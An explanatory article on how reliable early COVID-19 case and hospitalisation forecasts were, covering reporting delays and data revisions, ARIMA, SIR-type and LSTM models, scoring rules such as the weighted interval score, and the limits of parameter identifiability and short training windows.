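# How reliable were early COVID-19 case and hospitalisation forecasts? The effects of data revisions, short training windows and model choice

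## What the forecasts predicted, how they were made and how they are scored

From January 2020, research groups published hundreds of models that predicted how many COVID-19 cases a country or region would report, or how many patients its hospitals would admit, over the coming days or weeks. According to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, officials used case forecasts to help time restrictions, and hospitals used admission forecasts to plan staffing and postpone elective surgery.

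Checking these forecasts takes more than looking up what happened next. Health agencies revised the counts after publishing them, and modellers fitted many models to only a few days or weeks of data and disagreed about what kind of equation to use. Each of these problems can make a forecast wrong and can also distort the later check.

### From an infection to a number in a table

Infections enter the public case count after a delay, if at all. Suppose someone catches the virus on 1 March 2020. For the original strain, the meta-analysis *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time* puts the average time from infection to symptoms at 6.5 days, so this person feels ill around 7 or 8 March. They may then seek a test, wait a few days, or find that they don't qualify for one. If they get tested, a laboratory processes the sample and sends the result to a health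 office, which adds it to the public count.

If the illness becomes severe, the patient is admitted to hospital. Abdukahil, Abe and colleagues (2021), in *Ten months of temporal variation in the clinical journey of hospitalised patients*, followed patients in 47 countries and found a median of five days from first symptoms to admission, with the middle half of patients between one and eight days. Our patient is therefore admitted around 12 or 13 March. Admissions on that date roughly reflect transmission on 1 March, so a lockdown that began that day would take nearly two weeks to show up in them.

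Reports of one day's infections are also spread over many days, because people differ in how fast they fall ill and seek care (Gostic, McGough and colleagues, 2020, *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*). The delays also change over time. In Abdukahil and colleagues' data, the mean time from symptoms to admission was 6.8 days for people who fell ill in March 2020 and 4.3 days for those who fell ill in April.

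Infections also go uncounted at the same steps. People without symptoms often don't get tested, and people with mild illness may not either when tests are scarce. Epidemiologists call the share of infections that are counted "ascertainment", though *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* uses the word for the ratio of confirmed symptomatic cases to all people with symptoms. The share of infections counted could be very low. For Finland before April 2020, *Underreporting of SARS-CoV-2 infections during the first wave* gives a 95% range of 4 to 17 infections for every reported case, compared with 1 to 5 over the whole first wave.

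Detecting only a small share of infections does little harm to a forecast of *reported* cases as long as the share stays constant. If one infection in ten is always reported, the reported curve has the right shape at a tenth of the height. But if a region doubles the share it detects while infections stay level, reported cases double, and a model with no information about testing will extend the rise. Gostic and colleagues note that test availability, testing criteria and people's interest in being tested all changed during the pandemic. Hospital admissions depend less on testing, but they occur later in the course of infection, and a shortage of beds can distort them.

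A forecast needs an exact target, such as the number of cases in a particular place on a given day or in a given week. It also needs a horizon, which is the time between the forecast date and the day or week it predicts. Short-term forecasts usually have horizons of one to four weeks.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast predicts what will happen, so it has to account for everything that might affect the outcome, including restrictions that nobody has announced yet. A scenario projection estimates what would happen under stated assumptions, for example that people halve their contacts from 1 April. CDC notes that scenarios often run months or even years ahead because their purpose is to compare hypothetical situations.

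A forecast can be scored against what happened, but a scenario can be tested only where its assumptions came true. If a forecast predicts 500 admissions and 900 patients are admitted, it missed by 400. If a scenario assumes no lockdown and the government then imposes one, we learn almost nothing about the model from the low count that follows.

Scenarios and forecasts were easy to confuse in practice. Strictly, running an epidemic model with a fixed transmission rate produces a scenario, which describes what would happen if people kept behaving as they do now. Once the publisher attaches dates and numbers and drops that condition, the scenario becomes a forecast, and it seems fair to score it as one.

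### The same five days, reported twice

Every count has two dates, the day the event happened and the day the number was published. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes a US database that stores both dates for every observation, so users can retrieve the data exactly as they stood on a past date. Such a snapshot is called a data vintage.

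The table shows one German series as it stood on two different dates. The numbers come from the documentation of epinowcast, a software package for estimating counts that are still incomplete.

| Day of positive test (2021) | Hospitalisations reported by 18 July | Hospitalisations reported by 22 August | Share already in by 18 July |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 July | 43 | 72 | 60% |
| 15 July | 49 | 69 | 71% |
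| 16 July | 32 | 47 | 68% |
| 17 July | 27 | 65 | 42% |
| 18 July | 9 | 50 | 18% |

In the data available on 18 July, daily hospitalisations fell from 43 to 9. In the data available five weeks later, they fell from 72 to 50 over the same days, fluctuating a lot in between. The steep fall in the earlier data was mostly an artefact. The most recent days look lowest because their reports have had the least time to arrive. Statisticians call this problem right truncation, and they call the later addition of the missing reports backfill.

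The German series is especially slow to become complete because, as *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* points out, it counts each patient under the date of the case report, regardless of the date of admission. Someone who tested positive on 14 July and entered hospital ten days later would raise the count for 14 July. For 1 May that year, epinowcast's *Estimating the effective reproduction number in real-time for a single timeseries* lists a count of 234 hospitalisations on the day itself, 507 four days later and 868 after 29 days.

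Finalised data are the series after revisions have stopped or nearly stopped. The point at which data count as final is partly a matter of convention. In mid-August the counts for 17 and 18 July were 63 and 49, but by 22 August they had risen to 65 and 50.

Some backfill is regular enough to correct. If about 18% of a day's reports usually arrive on the day itself, dividing the first count by 0.18 gives a rough estimate of the final count, called a nowcast. Another software package, baselinenowcast, builds nowcasts from the delays seen in recent data. Other revisions follow no pattern. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, contrast US medical insurance claims, which fill in fairly predictably, with US case counts. Case counts could jump when an office cleared a backlog or changed its case definition, then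 change again when the data's compilers spread the spike back over earlier days.

Revisions could change early pandemic data substantially. Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon University research group that runs the US database, gives the example of COVID-related doctor visits in Pennsylvania on 1 May 2020. The estimate issued on 7 May was about 2.3% of all visits, but the later estimate was above 5%.

Incomplete days matter more when the training window, the stretch of past data used to fit a model, is short. McDonald and colleagues refitted their model every day to the latest 21 days of data, reasoning that older data might reflect a different phase of the epidemic. This short window was workable because they pooled 306 US regions, which gave them 6,426 data points for each fit. A group that modelled a single country with the same window would have had 21, and if the last five were incomplete,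 nearly a quarter of its data would have been misleading.

### Three ways to extend a curve

The simplest forecast is the persistence baseline, which assumes that next week's value will equal the latest one. To add uncertainty, McDonald and colleagues measure how far this baseline missed in the recent past and use the spread of those misses to set the forecast interval. A model that can't beat the baseline adds nothing useful to the latest count.

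An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) generalises the idea. It predicts a series from its own past values, past changes and past errors, and contains no theory of disease. The modeller picks three whole numbers. First comes $d$, the number of times to replace the series by its day-to-day changes. If $z_t$ is the series after that step, ARIMA$(p,d,q)$ has the form

$$z_t = c + \phi_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p z_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

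where $p$ is the number of past values, $q$ the number of past errors, $\varepsilon_t$ the random error on day $t$, and $c$, the $\phi$s and the $\theta$s are constants that the fit supplies. To forecast, the modeller sets future errors to zero and feeds each prediction back in as if it were data.

Suppose counts rose from 100 yesterday to 120 today. With the constant $c$ set to zero, ARIMA(0,1,0) predicts 120 for every future day, as the persistence baseline does. ARIMA(1,1,0) with $\phi_1 = 0.5$ halves the change each day, so it predicts 130, then 135, and levels off at 140. ARIMA(0,2,0) keeps adding 20 a day and predicts 140, 160 and 180. The same two counts can therefore produce a forecast that levels off or one that keeps rising, depending on which model the modeller chose beforehand. The prediction intervals are based on the size of past errors and widen with the horizon. For ARIMA(0,1,0),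 they are twice as wide four days ahead as one day ahead.

SIR-type models start from transmission. The basic version divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$), and moves them along:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N}, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

Here $\beta$ is the rate at which an infectious person passes on the virus and $\gamma$ is the rate of recovery, so $1/\gamma$ is the average infectious period. The reproduction number, the average number of people one infectious person infects, is $\beta S/(\gamma N)$. A common variant, SEIR, adds an "exposed" state for people who carry the virus but can't yet transmit it.

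At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at rate $\beta - \gamma$. With $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ per day, the reproduction number is 2 and infections double about every three and a half days. Growth slows as fewer people remain susceptible, and in this example $I$ peaks once half the population has caught the virus. Growth can also slow because $\beta$ falls, for instance when people stay at home, but the equations don't predict that change, so the modeller has to estimate it from recent data or assume it.

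The equations also produce infections, whereas the data are reports, so modellers have to convert one to the other. They usually multiply new infections by a reporting share and shift them by a delay, then do the same for hospital admissions with a smaller share and a longer delay. Even constant under-counting can make forecasts worse, because a model that treats reported cases as all infections will leave far too many people susceptible and predict the slowdown too late. The basic equations give a single curve without intervals, so modellers have to represent uncertainty by adding noise or using a range of plausible values for $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

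Learning models drop both the fixed linear form and the theory of transmission. A common choice for time series is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It carries forward a store of numbers $c_t$ and an output state $h_t$, and updates them with each new input $x_t$, such as today's count:

$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

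$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o), \qquad \tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t), \qquad \hat{y}_{t+1} = v \cdot h_t + b$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. So $f_t$ sets how much of the old store to keep, $i_t$ how much of the new material $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and $o_t$ how much to output. The last equation turns the state into tomorrow's predicted count $\hat{y}_{t+1}$. Training adjusts all the weights (the $W$s, $U$s, $b$s and $v$) until predictions on past data are close to the counts that followed. For longer horizons, the modeller feeds predictions back in, as with ARIMA, or trains the network to predict several days at once.

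An LSTM with 50 units and a single input has 10,400 weights before the final prediction step, whereas the ARIMA(1,1,0) above has one coefficient and the basic SIR model has two rates plus its starting values. Sixty days of counts from one country are just sixty numbers, so a learning model needs data from many places, limits on its flexibility, or both. An LSTM also has no built-in tendency to continue an exponential rise. Every entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, which caps the prediction, and if counts stayed below 500 during training, the data contain no example of what follows 5,000.

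The families overlap. McDonald and colleagues' main model resembles ARIMA in that it predicts future case rates from a weighted sum of today's rate and the rates 7 and 14 days ago. But it fits a separate equation for each of seven points of the forecast distribution, from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point, so it produces its intervals directly.

### Scoring a forecast

Once the outcome is in, the plainest score is the percentage error, $100 \times (m-y)/y$, for a point forecast $m$ and an outcome $y$. Take the German table again. The persistence rule, applied on 18 July, would have used the latest value and predicted 9 hospitalisations for 19 July. The count for 19 July eventually reached 36, so the error was −75%. With the later data the same rule would have predicted 50, an error of +39%. The backfill turned a forecast that was too high into one that was far too low. (18 July was also a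 Sunday. Weekday patterns are one reason why many modellers predict weekly totals or seven-day averages.)

An average of absolute percentage errors favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any amount. Small misses also produce large percentage errors when counts are low. For example, predicting two cases when one occurs is a 100% error.

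Percentage errors look smaller when the target is a cumulative total. Suppose a country has had 10,000 cases so far, and a model predicts 1,000 more next week but only 500 occur. The error is 100% for new cases but under 5% for the cumulative total, where the model predicted 11,000 and the actual figure was 10,500. A low percentage error in an early paper may therefore reflect only the use of a cumulative target. A common alternative is the root mean squared error, which *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) applies to forecast medians. This measure squares each error before averaging, so a few bad weeks near a peak can outweigh months of decent forecasts.

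None of these measures accounts for the forecast's stated uncertainty. Coverage does so by measuring the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated prediction interval. A sound 95% interval should contain about 95% of them. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater signals, computes coverage for each date as the proportion of locations whose interval contained the outcome. This is sensible because most intervals could miss the outcome in the same week if a wave turned everywhere at once, yet the average over the year could still look respectable. But coverage alone is easy to satisfy with very wide intervals, since one from zero to the whole population always contains the outcome.

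The weighted interval score (WIS) penalises prediction intervals both for missing the observed value and for being wide. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) set it out for COVID-19 forecasts in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, and *EpiFlow* calls it the field's de facto standard. The calculation starts with the score of a single interval with lower end $l$, upper end $u$ and nominal coverage $1 - \alpha$, so $\alpha = 0.2$ for an 80% interval.

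$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u)$$

The first term is the width. The other two are penalties: the symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so they apply only when the outcome lies outside. With $K$ intervals and a median $m$, the full score is

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

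Lower scores are better. If a forecast for next week's admissions has a median of 100 and one 80% interval from 80 to 130, then $K = 1$ and the interval score gets a weight of 0.1.

If 110 patients arrive, the outcome is inside. The interval score is just the width, 50, and the median is off by 10:

$$WIS = \frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 50}{1.5} = 6.7$$

If 150 arrive, the outcome is 20 above the upper end. The penalty is $10 \times 20 = 200$, the interval score is 250, and the median is off by 50:

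$$WIS = \frac{0.5 \times 50 + 0.1 \times 250}{1.5} = 33.3$$

With the same median but a narrower interval of 95 to 105, the forecast would have scored 7.3 and 47.3 on the same two outcomes. With a wider interval of 40 to 200, it would have scored 14.0 and 27.3. The narrower interval does better on the first outcome and the wider one on the second. The WIS is a proper score, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. For a point forecast without an interval, the WIS equals the absolute error, so forecasts with and without intervals can be compared on the same scale.

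In practice $K$ is usually larger than 1. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public project that collects forecasts from many teams before the outcome is known, chose a median and 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. The 2026 comparison of neural networks and mechanistic models uses the same set.

The weighted interval score (WIS) reflects a judgement about which mistakes matter. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital bed need when the outcome is 190. The first is centred on 60 and fairly spread out, and the second is centred on 80 and narrower. The first does slightly better on the logarithmic score, an older measure that depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome. The second does better on the WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its predictions were closer to 190. The WIS ranking seems right for a hospital manager, though someone mainly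 worried about overconfidence could reasonably disagree.

Because the WIS is in the units of the target, a large state can dominate a small one in an average, and a raw score of 30 means little by itself. Relative WIS addresses this by dividing one forecaster's score by another's, or by the baseline's. A value below 1 means the first forecaster was more accurate. When many models compete, the hubs compare them in pairs and take the geometric mean of each model's score ratios. McDonald and colleagues divide by the flat-line forecast, whereas *EpiFlow* uses ARIMA as its baseline, so the same model could look better in one paper than in the other.

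### Why a good fit proves little

A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a model forecasts well, though many papers rely on it. A fourth-degree polynomial can fit any five daily values exactly, including the German values of 72, 69, 47, 65 and 50. The polynomial fitted to those values forecasts −203 hospitalisations for the next day. The flat line fits the same five values badly but forecasts 50, and the outcome was 36.

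No serious group forecast with such a polynomial, but milder versions of the problem are common. A model with enough adjustable numbers fits the noise along with the trend, and then extends the noise into the forecast. With too few data, quite different models fit equally well. For example, an SIR model with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.2$ has the same early growth rate as one with $\beta = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, but infections peak after half the population has caught the virus in the first and after two-thirds in the second. Cumulative curves make it even harder to tell models apart, since they can only rise (corrections aside) and almost any smooth rising function will track them closely. If counts for the last few days are incomplete, a model that fits them closely will reproduce a decline that never happened.

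Even a model that had captured the past correctly could fail, because people changed their behaviour, governments changed the rules and health offices changed who could get a test. A model's fit to past data contains no information about these changes. Evidence that a model can forecast comes from comparing its forecasts with outcomes that were not used to build it. A modeller can make this comparison by publishing a forecast and waiting, or by running a backtest, which reruns the model on past dates and should use the data as they stood on those dates.

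## What theory and simulation say about forecasting from an early epidemic curve

Early case counts contain a lot of information about how fast an epidemic is growing and very little about how large it will get. In the SIR model, early infections grow exponentially at rate $r = \beta-\gamma$, so the number of infectious people is $I(t) \approx I_0e^{rt}$ and daily new infections are about $\beta I_0e^{rt}$. If a constant share $p$ of them reaches the public count, the logarithm of daily reported cases $y_t$ is

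$$\ln y_t \approx \ln(p\beta I_0) + rt$$

This is a straight line, which has only a slope and an intercept. A perfect fit gives the growth rate $r$ and the product $p\beta I_0$, but the formula has four unknowns ($p$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $I_0$). Any $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with the same difference fit equally well, because changing $p$ or $I_0$ can keep the intercept the same. Modellers call a parameter identifiable if the available data can determine its value, so here $r$ is identifiable but $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately are not.

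### The same early curve, two epidemics

Suppose reported cases grow at $r = 0.2$ per day. The table shows two SIR models that both match this growth.

| | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.25$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Average infectious period | 10 days | 4 days |
| Basic reproduction number $R_0$ | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Share who ever catch the virus | 94% | 73% |
| Largest share infectious at once | 30% | 12% |

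$R_0$ is the reproduction number when everyone is susceptible, and in this model it equals $1 + r/\gamma$. The share $z$ who ever catch the virus solves $z = 1 - e^{-R_0z}$, and the largest share infectious at once is $1 - (1+\ln R_0)/R_0$. If a hospital planned for $\gamma = 0.25$ but the true value was $0.1$, the peak would be two and a half times as high as planned, and the hospital could not have foreseen this from the early case counts.

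Forecasting is harder still because the share of infections that get reported is unknown. Suppose a city of a million people has 10,000 reported cases so far and $R_0 = 3$. If the city counts every infection, 1% of people have caught the virus and the final reported total will be about 940,000. If it counts one in ten, 10% have caught it and the final reported total will be about 94,000. The peak also comes about eleven and a half days sooner in the second case, because infections growing at 0.2 per day take that long to increase tenfold.

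In *Limits of epidemic prediction using SIR models*, Melikechi, Young and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic among ten million people with $\beta = 0.21$ and $\gamma = 0.07$, which roughly resembles New York City before its lockdown in March 2020. They added random noise to the daily counts and fitted the SIR model to 1,000 noisy copies. The true $R_0$ was 3, but the estimates ranged from 1.88 to 5.01, even though the data ran until over half the population had caught the virus. The estimated pairs of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lay close to a line along which $\beta - \gamma$ hardly changed.

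The noise in that simulation was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 32,000 cases every day, even on days with few infections. Milder noise reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Melikechi and colleagues also derive a formula for how often a statistical test would miss a given difference between two sets of parameters. With 60 days of data, every infection diagnosed and noise of 20%, the formula implies that the test would miss the difference between an $R_0$ of 3 and one of about 2.2 half the time. Confusing the two would put the predicted total off by nearly 10% of the population.

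They also fitted real counts from the first two weeks of the New York epidemic, from 29 February to 14 March 2020. Assuming that 5% of infections were reported, the best fit had $\beta = 4.82$ and $\gamma = 4.22$, which means an $R_0$ of 1.14 and an average infectious period of under six hours. Nobody would accept that as a description of COVID-19. The model can still follow the rise in the counts, because only the difference of 0.60 per day matters for that. (Part of the rise was probably an expansion of testing.)

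Even data from a complete wave may not determine a model's parameters. Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke (2026), in *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model*, fitted New York's Omicron wave of winter 2021–22. One fit has an infectious period of 2.9 days and an $R_0$ of about 1.5, and another has 25.6 days and about 5.5. The curves nearly coincide, with initial growth rates of 0.174 and 0.175 per day. Shayak and colleagues prove that noise-free data would determine $R_0$, through the ratio of the final rate of decline to the initial rate of growth. The final rates of decline in their two fits differ, at 13% and 4% per day, but the curves separate only slightly in the tail of the wave. Forecasters in March 2020 did not yet have data from the tail of their wave.

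Many groups took the infectious period, and hence $\gamma$, from other sources such as contact tracing or clinical studies, which let them calculate $R_0$ from $r$. But in January and February 2020 those estimates were uncertain, and the difference between an infectious period of four days and one of ten is enough to produce the two epidemics in the table. Knowing $\gamma$ also doesn't determine $p$. Published estimates of $R_0$ for COVID-19 ranged from 0.4 to 12.58, according to a review that Shayak and colleagues cite.

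### Why a more realistic model can do worse

The SEIR model, with its exposed state, seems an improvement on SIR for COVID-19, but it also adds a parameter. If the average exposed period is $1/\kappa$ days, the early growth rate and $R_0$ are related by

$$R_0 = \left(1+\frac{r}{\kappa}\right)\left(1+\frac{r}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, a three-day exposed period raises $R_0$ from 3 to 4.8. The early curve is still a straight line on a log scale, so it can't show whether the exposed period is three days, one day or zero.

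Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020), in *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, used confirmed cases from Wuhan to study why published predictions for the city differed so widely. They mainly blame nonidentifiability. According to *From apparent to true*, their argument is that several combinations of the transmission rate and the ratio of cases to infections fit the same data equally well but can lead to very different predictions. Li, a co-author of the study, names this ratio as a root cause in the talk *Nonidentifiability in Parameter Estimation of Simple and Complex Epidemic Models*, because it is unknown and highly variable.

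Roda and colleagues compared SIR with SEIR using the Akaike information criterion, $2k - 2\ln L$, where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the probability of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, and each extra parameter adds 2, so adding one lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to offset that penalty. SIR scored much better than SEIR.

The result means that confirmed cases contained too little information to justify estimating the exposed period, not that the period doesn't exist. The criterion also judges models on past counts alone, which is weak evidence about their forecasts. Still, the result undercuts the assumption that a more detailed model must give a more trustworthy prediction. That assumption is safer when the extra values come from good outside evidence than when the modeller has to fit them to the case curve.

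### The price of a short window

Although $r$ is identifiable, it takes time to estimate well. Suppose a modeller fits a straight line to the logarithms of $n$ daily counts, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and each has an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The least-squares slope and its variance are

$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,x_t}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}$$

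where $\bar t$ is the middle of the window. For consecutive days the sum in the denominator is $n(n^2-1)/12$, so the standard error is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

The error in the estimated slope is roughly inversely proportional to the number of days raised to the power 1.5, so doubling the window cuts the error by nearly two-thirds. The added days provide more data, and they also lie further from the middle of the window, which makes the slope estimate more precise.

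With $\sigma = 0.2$, a typical count is off by about 20%, and seven days of such counts give a standard error of 0.038 per day in the estimated growth rate. A forecast multiplies this error by the horizon and then exponentiates it, so the 95% limits for growth over 14 days are a factor of $e^{1.96 \times 14 \times 0.038}$, or about 2.8, above and below the estimate. If the best estimate is that daily cases will quadruple in two weeks, the 95% interval runs from a 1.4-fold to an 11-fold rise.

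| Training window | Error factor, 1 week | Error factor, 2 weeks | Error factor, 4 weeks | Growth fitted after a fall from 0.20 to 0.05 a week ago |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 days | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 0.05 |
| 14 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 0.12 |
| 21 days | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.16 |

These error factors are too small. They treat $\sigma$ as known, and estimating it from the same seven points raises the factor of 2.8 to about 3.9. They also leave out uncertainty about the current level of cases and treat errors as independent from day to day, although a backlog or a change in testing can shift several days' counts in the same direction.

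Most of all, they assume that growth stays constant, and the last column of the table shows what happens when it doesn't. The fitted slope is a weighted average of the daily changes in log counts, and the change from day $j$ to day $j+1$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{6j(n-j)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The weights on the daily changes are largest in the middle of the window and smallest at both ends. If growth fell from 0.20 to 0.05 per day a week ago, the last seven daily changes get 29% of the weight in a 21-day window. The fitted growth is then 0.16 per day, and a two-week forecast at that rate is more than four times too high. A seven-day window avoids this bias because it covers only the slower growth.

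Which window is better depends on how much growth changed. With 20% noise and a single change a week ago, the seven-day window has a smaller average squared error in $r$ than the 21-day window only if growth changed by more than about 0.05 per day. Lockdowns in spring 2020 could change growth by more than that, but in an ordinary week it may well drift by less. A modeller at the time wouldn't know which case applied, because a seven-day window is too noisy to reveal a modest change reliably. Consistent with this, Gnanvi, Salako and colleagues (2021), in *On the reliability of predictions on Covid-19 dynamics*, found no significant relationship between window length and accuracy in real forecasts of cumulative cases.

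### When the last few days are incomplete

Backfill adds an error that is always downward. If a day's count is only 40% complete, its natural logarithm is too low by 0.92. The least complete days are at the end of the window, where a single point affects the slope most.

Suppose cases are truly growing at 0.10 per day, and the last three days are 90%, 70% and 40% complete. In a seven-day window those days lie one, two and three days after the middle, and the sum in the denominator is 28. The slope therefore changes by

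$$\frac{1\times\ln 0.9 + 2\times\ln 0.7 + 3\times\ln 0.4}{28} = -0.127$$

The seven-day fit gives a growth rate of −0.03 per day, so an epidemic that is doubling every week appears to be shrinking. In a 21-day window, the same three days lower the slope by only 0.017, and the fitted growth rate is 0.08 per day. Cases will actually rise fourfold over the next two weeks. Starting from the correct current level, the 21-day fit predicts a 3.2-fold rise and the seven-day fit predicts a fall of about a third.

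Dropping the incomplete days removes this bias but makes forecasts from a short window much less precise. Dropping three days from a seven-day window raises the error factor for two-week growth from 2.8 to nearly 12, while dropping three from a 21-day window raises it only from 1.2 to 1.3. The modeller can instead correct the counts with a nowcast. If the last day is 50% complete when the modeller expects 40%, the corrected count is too high, and the fitted growth rate is too high by 0.024 per day in the seven-day window and by 0.003 in the 21-day window.

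The errors from revisions and from changing growth can also offset each other. If the three incomplete days are added to the earlier case, in which growth fell from 0.20 to 0.05 a week ago, the seven-day window gives −0.08, the 14-day window 0.08 and the 21-day window 0.14. The 14-day estimate is closest to the current rate of 0.05, but only by luck, because its old data push the estimate up while the missing reports pull it down. A forecaster who found that a two-week window worked well on such data might credit the window, and would then overestimate growth once reporting improved. This arithmetic is separate from the published evidence on how large revisions were and which windows did best.

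Faranda, Pérez Castillo and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation*, tested how much the latest count matters for long-range predictions. They fitted a logistic curve, a common S-shaped function, to cumulative cases:

$$C(t) = \frac{a}{1+be^{-ct}}$$

Here $a$ is the final total. They replaced the last cumulative count with a random value whose standard deviation was 20% of the true count, and repeated this 100 times for the UK, France and Italy, using data from March 2020. Early in an epidemic, this could change the predicted final total by several orders of magnitude. Similar errors in the first or middle count made very little difference. For France, every fit to the unaltered data had an $R^2$ (the usual measure of fit, with a maximum of 1) above 0.99, whatever final total it implied.

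The instability follows from the formula. Long before the curve bends, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so $C(t) \approx (a/b)e^{ct}$. The data then determine $c$ and the ratio $a/b$, but $a$ itself can take almost any value. This curve is not based on a theory of transmission, but it has the same nonidentifiability problem as the SIR model.

But a 20% error in a cumulative total is a severe test. At growth of 0.2 per day, one day's cases make up about 18% of the total, so losing 20% is worse than losing the whole of the last day. The three incomplete days in the example above remove only about 9%. Some of the random values would even make the cumulative total fall, which a careful modeller should notice. Faranda and colleagues also ran an SEIR model in which the transmission or recovery rate varied randomly by about 20% from day to day, and there the final total changed by only about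 20%. That model starts with a fixed 50,000 susceptible people, which limits its total. The logistic forecasts vary so widely because the curve has no such limit.

Alberti and Faranda (2020), in *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths*, repeated the exercise for Chinese provinces and Italian regions, with windows of 7, 14 and 30 days and an error of up to 30% either way in the last count. The forecast range was generally wide in the first week and narrower once the epidemic had matured, although in Lombardy the upper limit was still very uncertain after two weeks. They judged the fits by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For China it was 0.75 with the first week of data, 0.50 with the first two weeks and 0.10 with the first 30 days, and values below 0.23 passed their test. For Italy it was 0.35 with the first 30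 days, above the limit of 0.30, but it fell to 0.15 with another week of data.

The longer windows also reached a later stage of the epidemic, so the results don't establish that 30 days of data are enough in China or 37 in Italy. By day 30, new cases in China had already passed their peak. In Puglia, in southern Italy, estimates of the peak date were still unstable after 37 days because the epidemic had started later there. The test also seems to compare each curve with the whole series, including the days used to fit it, so part of the improvement from longer windows is automatic. The results do support the conclusion that a logistic curve becomes informative about the final total once growth has visibly slowed, and that the number of days since the first case is a poor guide to when this happens.

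### Predicting the turning point

In late March 2020, growth in Spain was slowing and officials wanted to know when cases would peak. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, showed that officials could infer little from the slowdown. Their model adds a confined state to SIR. Susceptible people enter confinement at rate $q$ and leave it at rate $p$ (a different $p$ from the reporting share above), so in the long run a share $p/(p+q)$ of them stays exposed to infection. If $R_0$ times that share is below 1, the lockdown makes infections decline. Otherwise infections keep growing, but more slowly, until enough people have caught the virus.

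In both cases growth slows. With the median values from the Spanish fit, the growth rate starts at 0.40 per day and falls towards 0.02, so the doubling time lengthens from under two days to about a month, but cases never peak. The fall is gradual, and on 29 March, 18 days after schools closed, the rate would still be about 0.13 per day. An observer on that date would see a clear slowdown but couldn't know whether the rate would settle slightly above or slightly below zero.

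Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible parameter values and their probabilities. The lockdown caused a peak in only 26% of the plausible epidemics, and cases kept growing in the rest. The number of active cases peaked around 18 April. However, the forecast assumed that existing measures would continue, and the government closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

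A simulation by Castro and colleagues shows that complete reporting wouldn't by itself make an epidemic's turning point predictable. They generated error-free data from their own model and fitted only the growing phase, but the plausible trajectories still diverged. The fit gave a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control, when it was not. Adding days to the fit didn't always narrow the range. Some of the spread may come from the fitting, because the method still allowed for noise of unknown size and used a simplified formula for the curve.

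A different simulation gave more hopeful results about peaks. Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023), in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time*, calculated how much more probable the true value of each quantity becomes as daily data accumulate. In a fast simulated outbreak, five days of data made the true growth rate over 25 times more probable. The timing and height of the peak also became clear fairly quickly, but $R_0$ and the final size stayed uncertain for much longer. Slow-growing and milder outbreaks were generally harder to learn about, even though they supplied more days of data before the peak.

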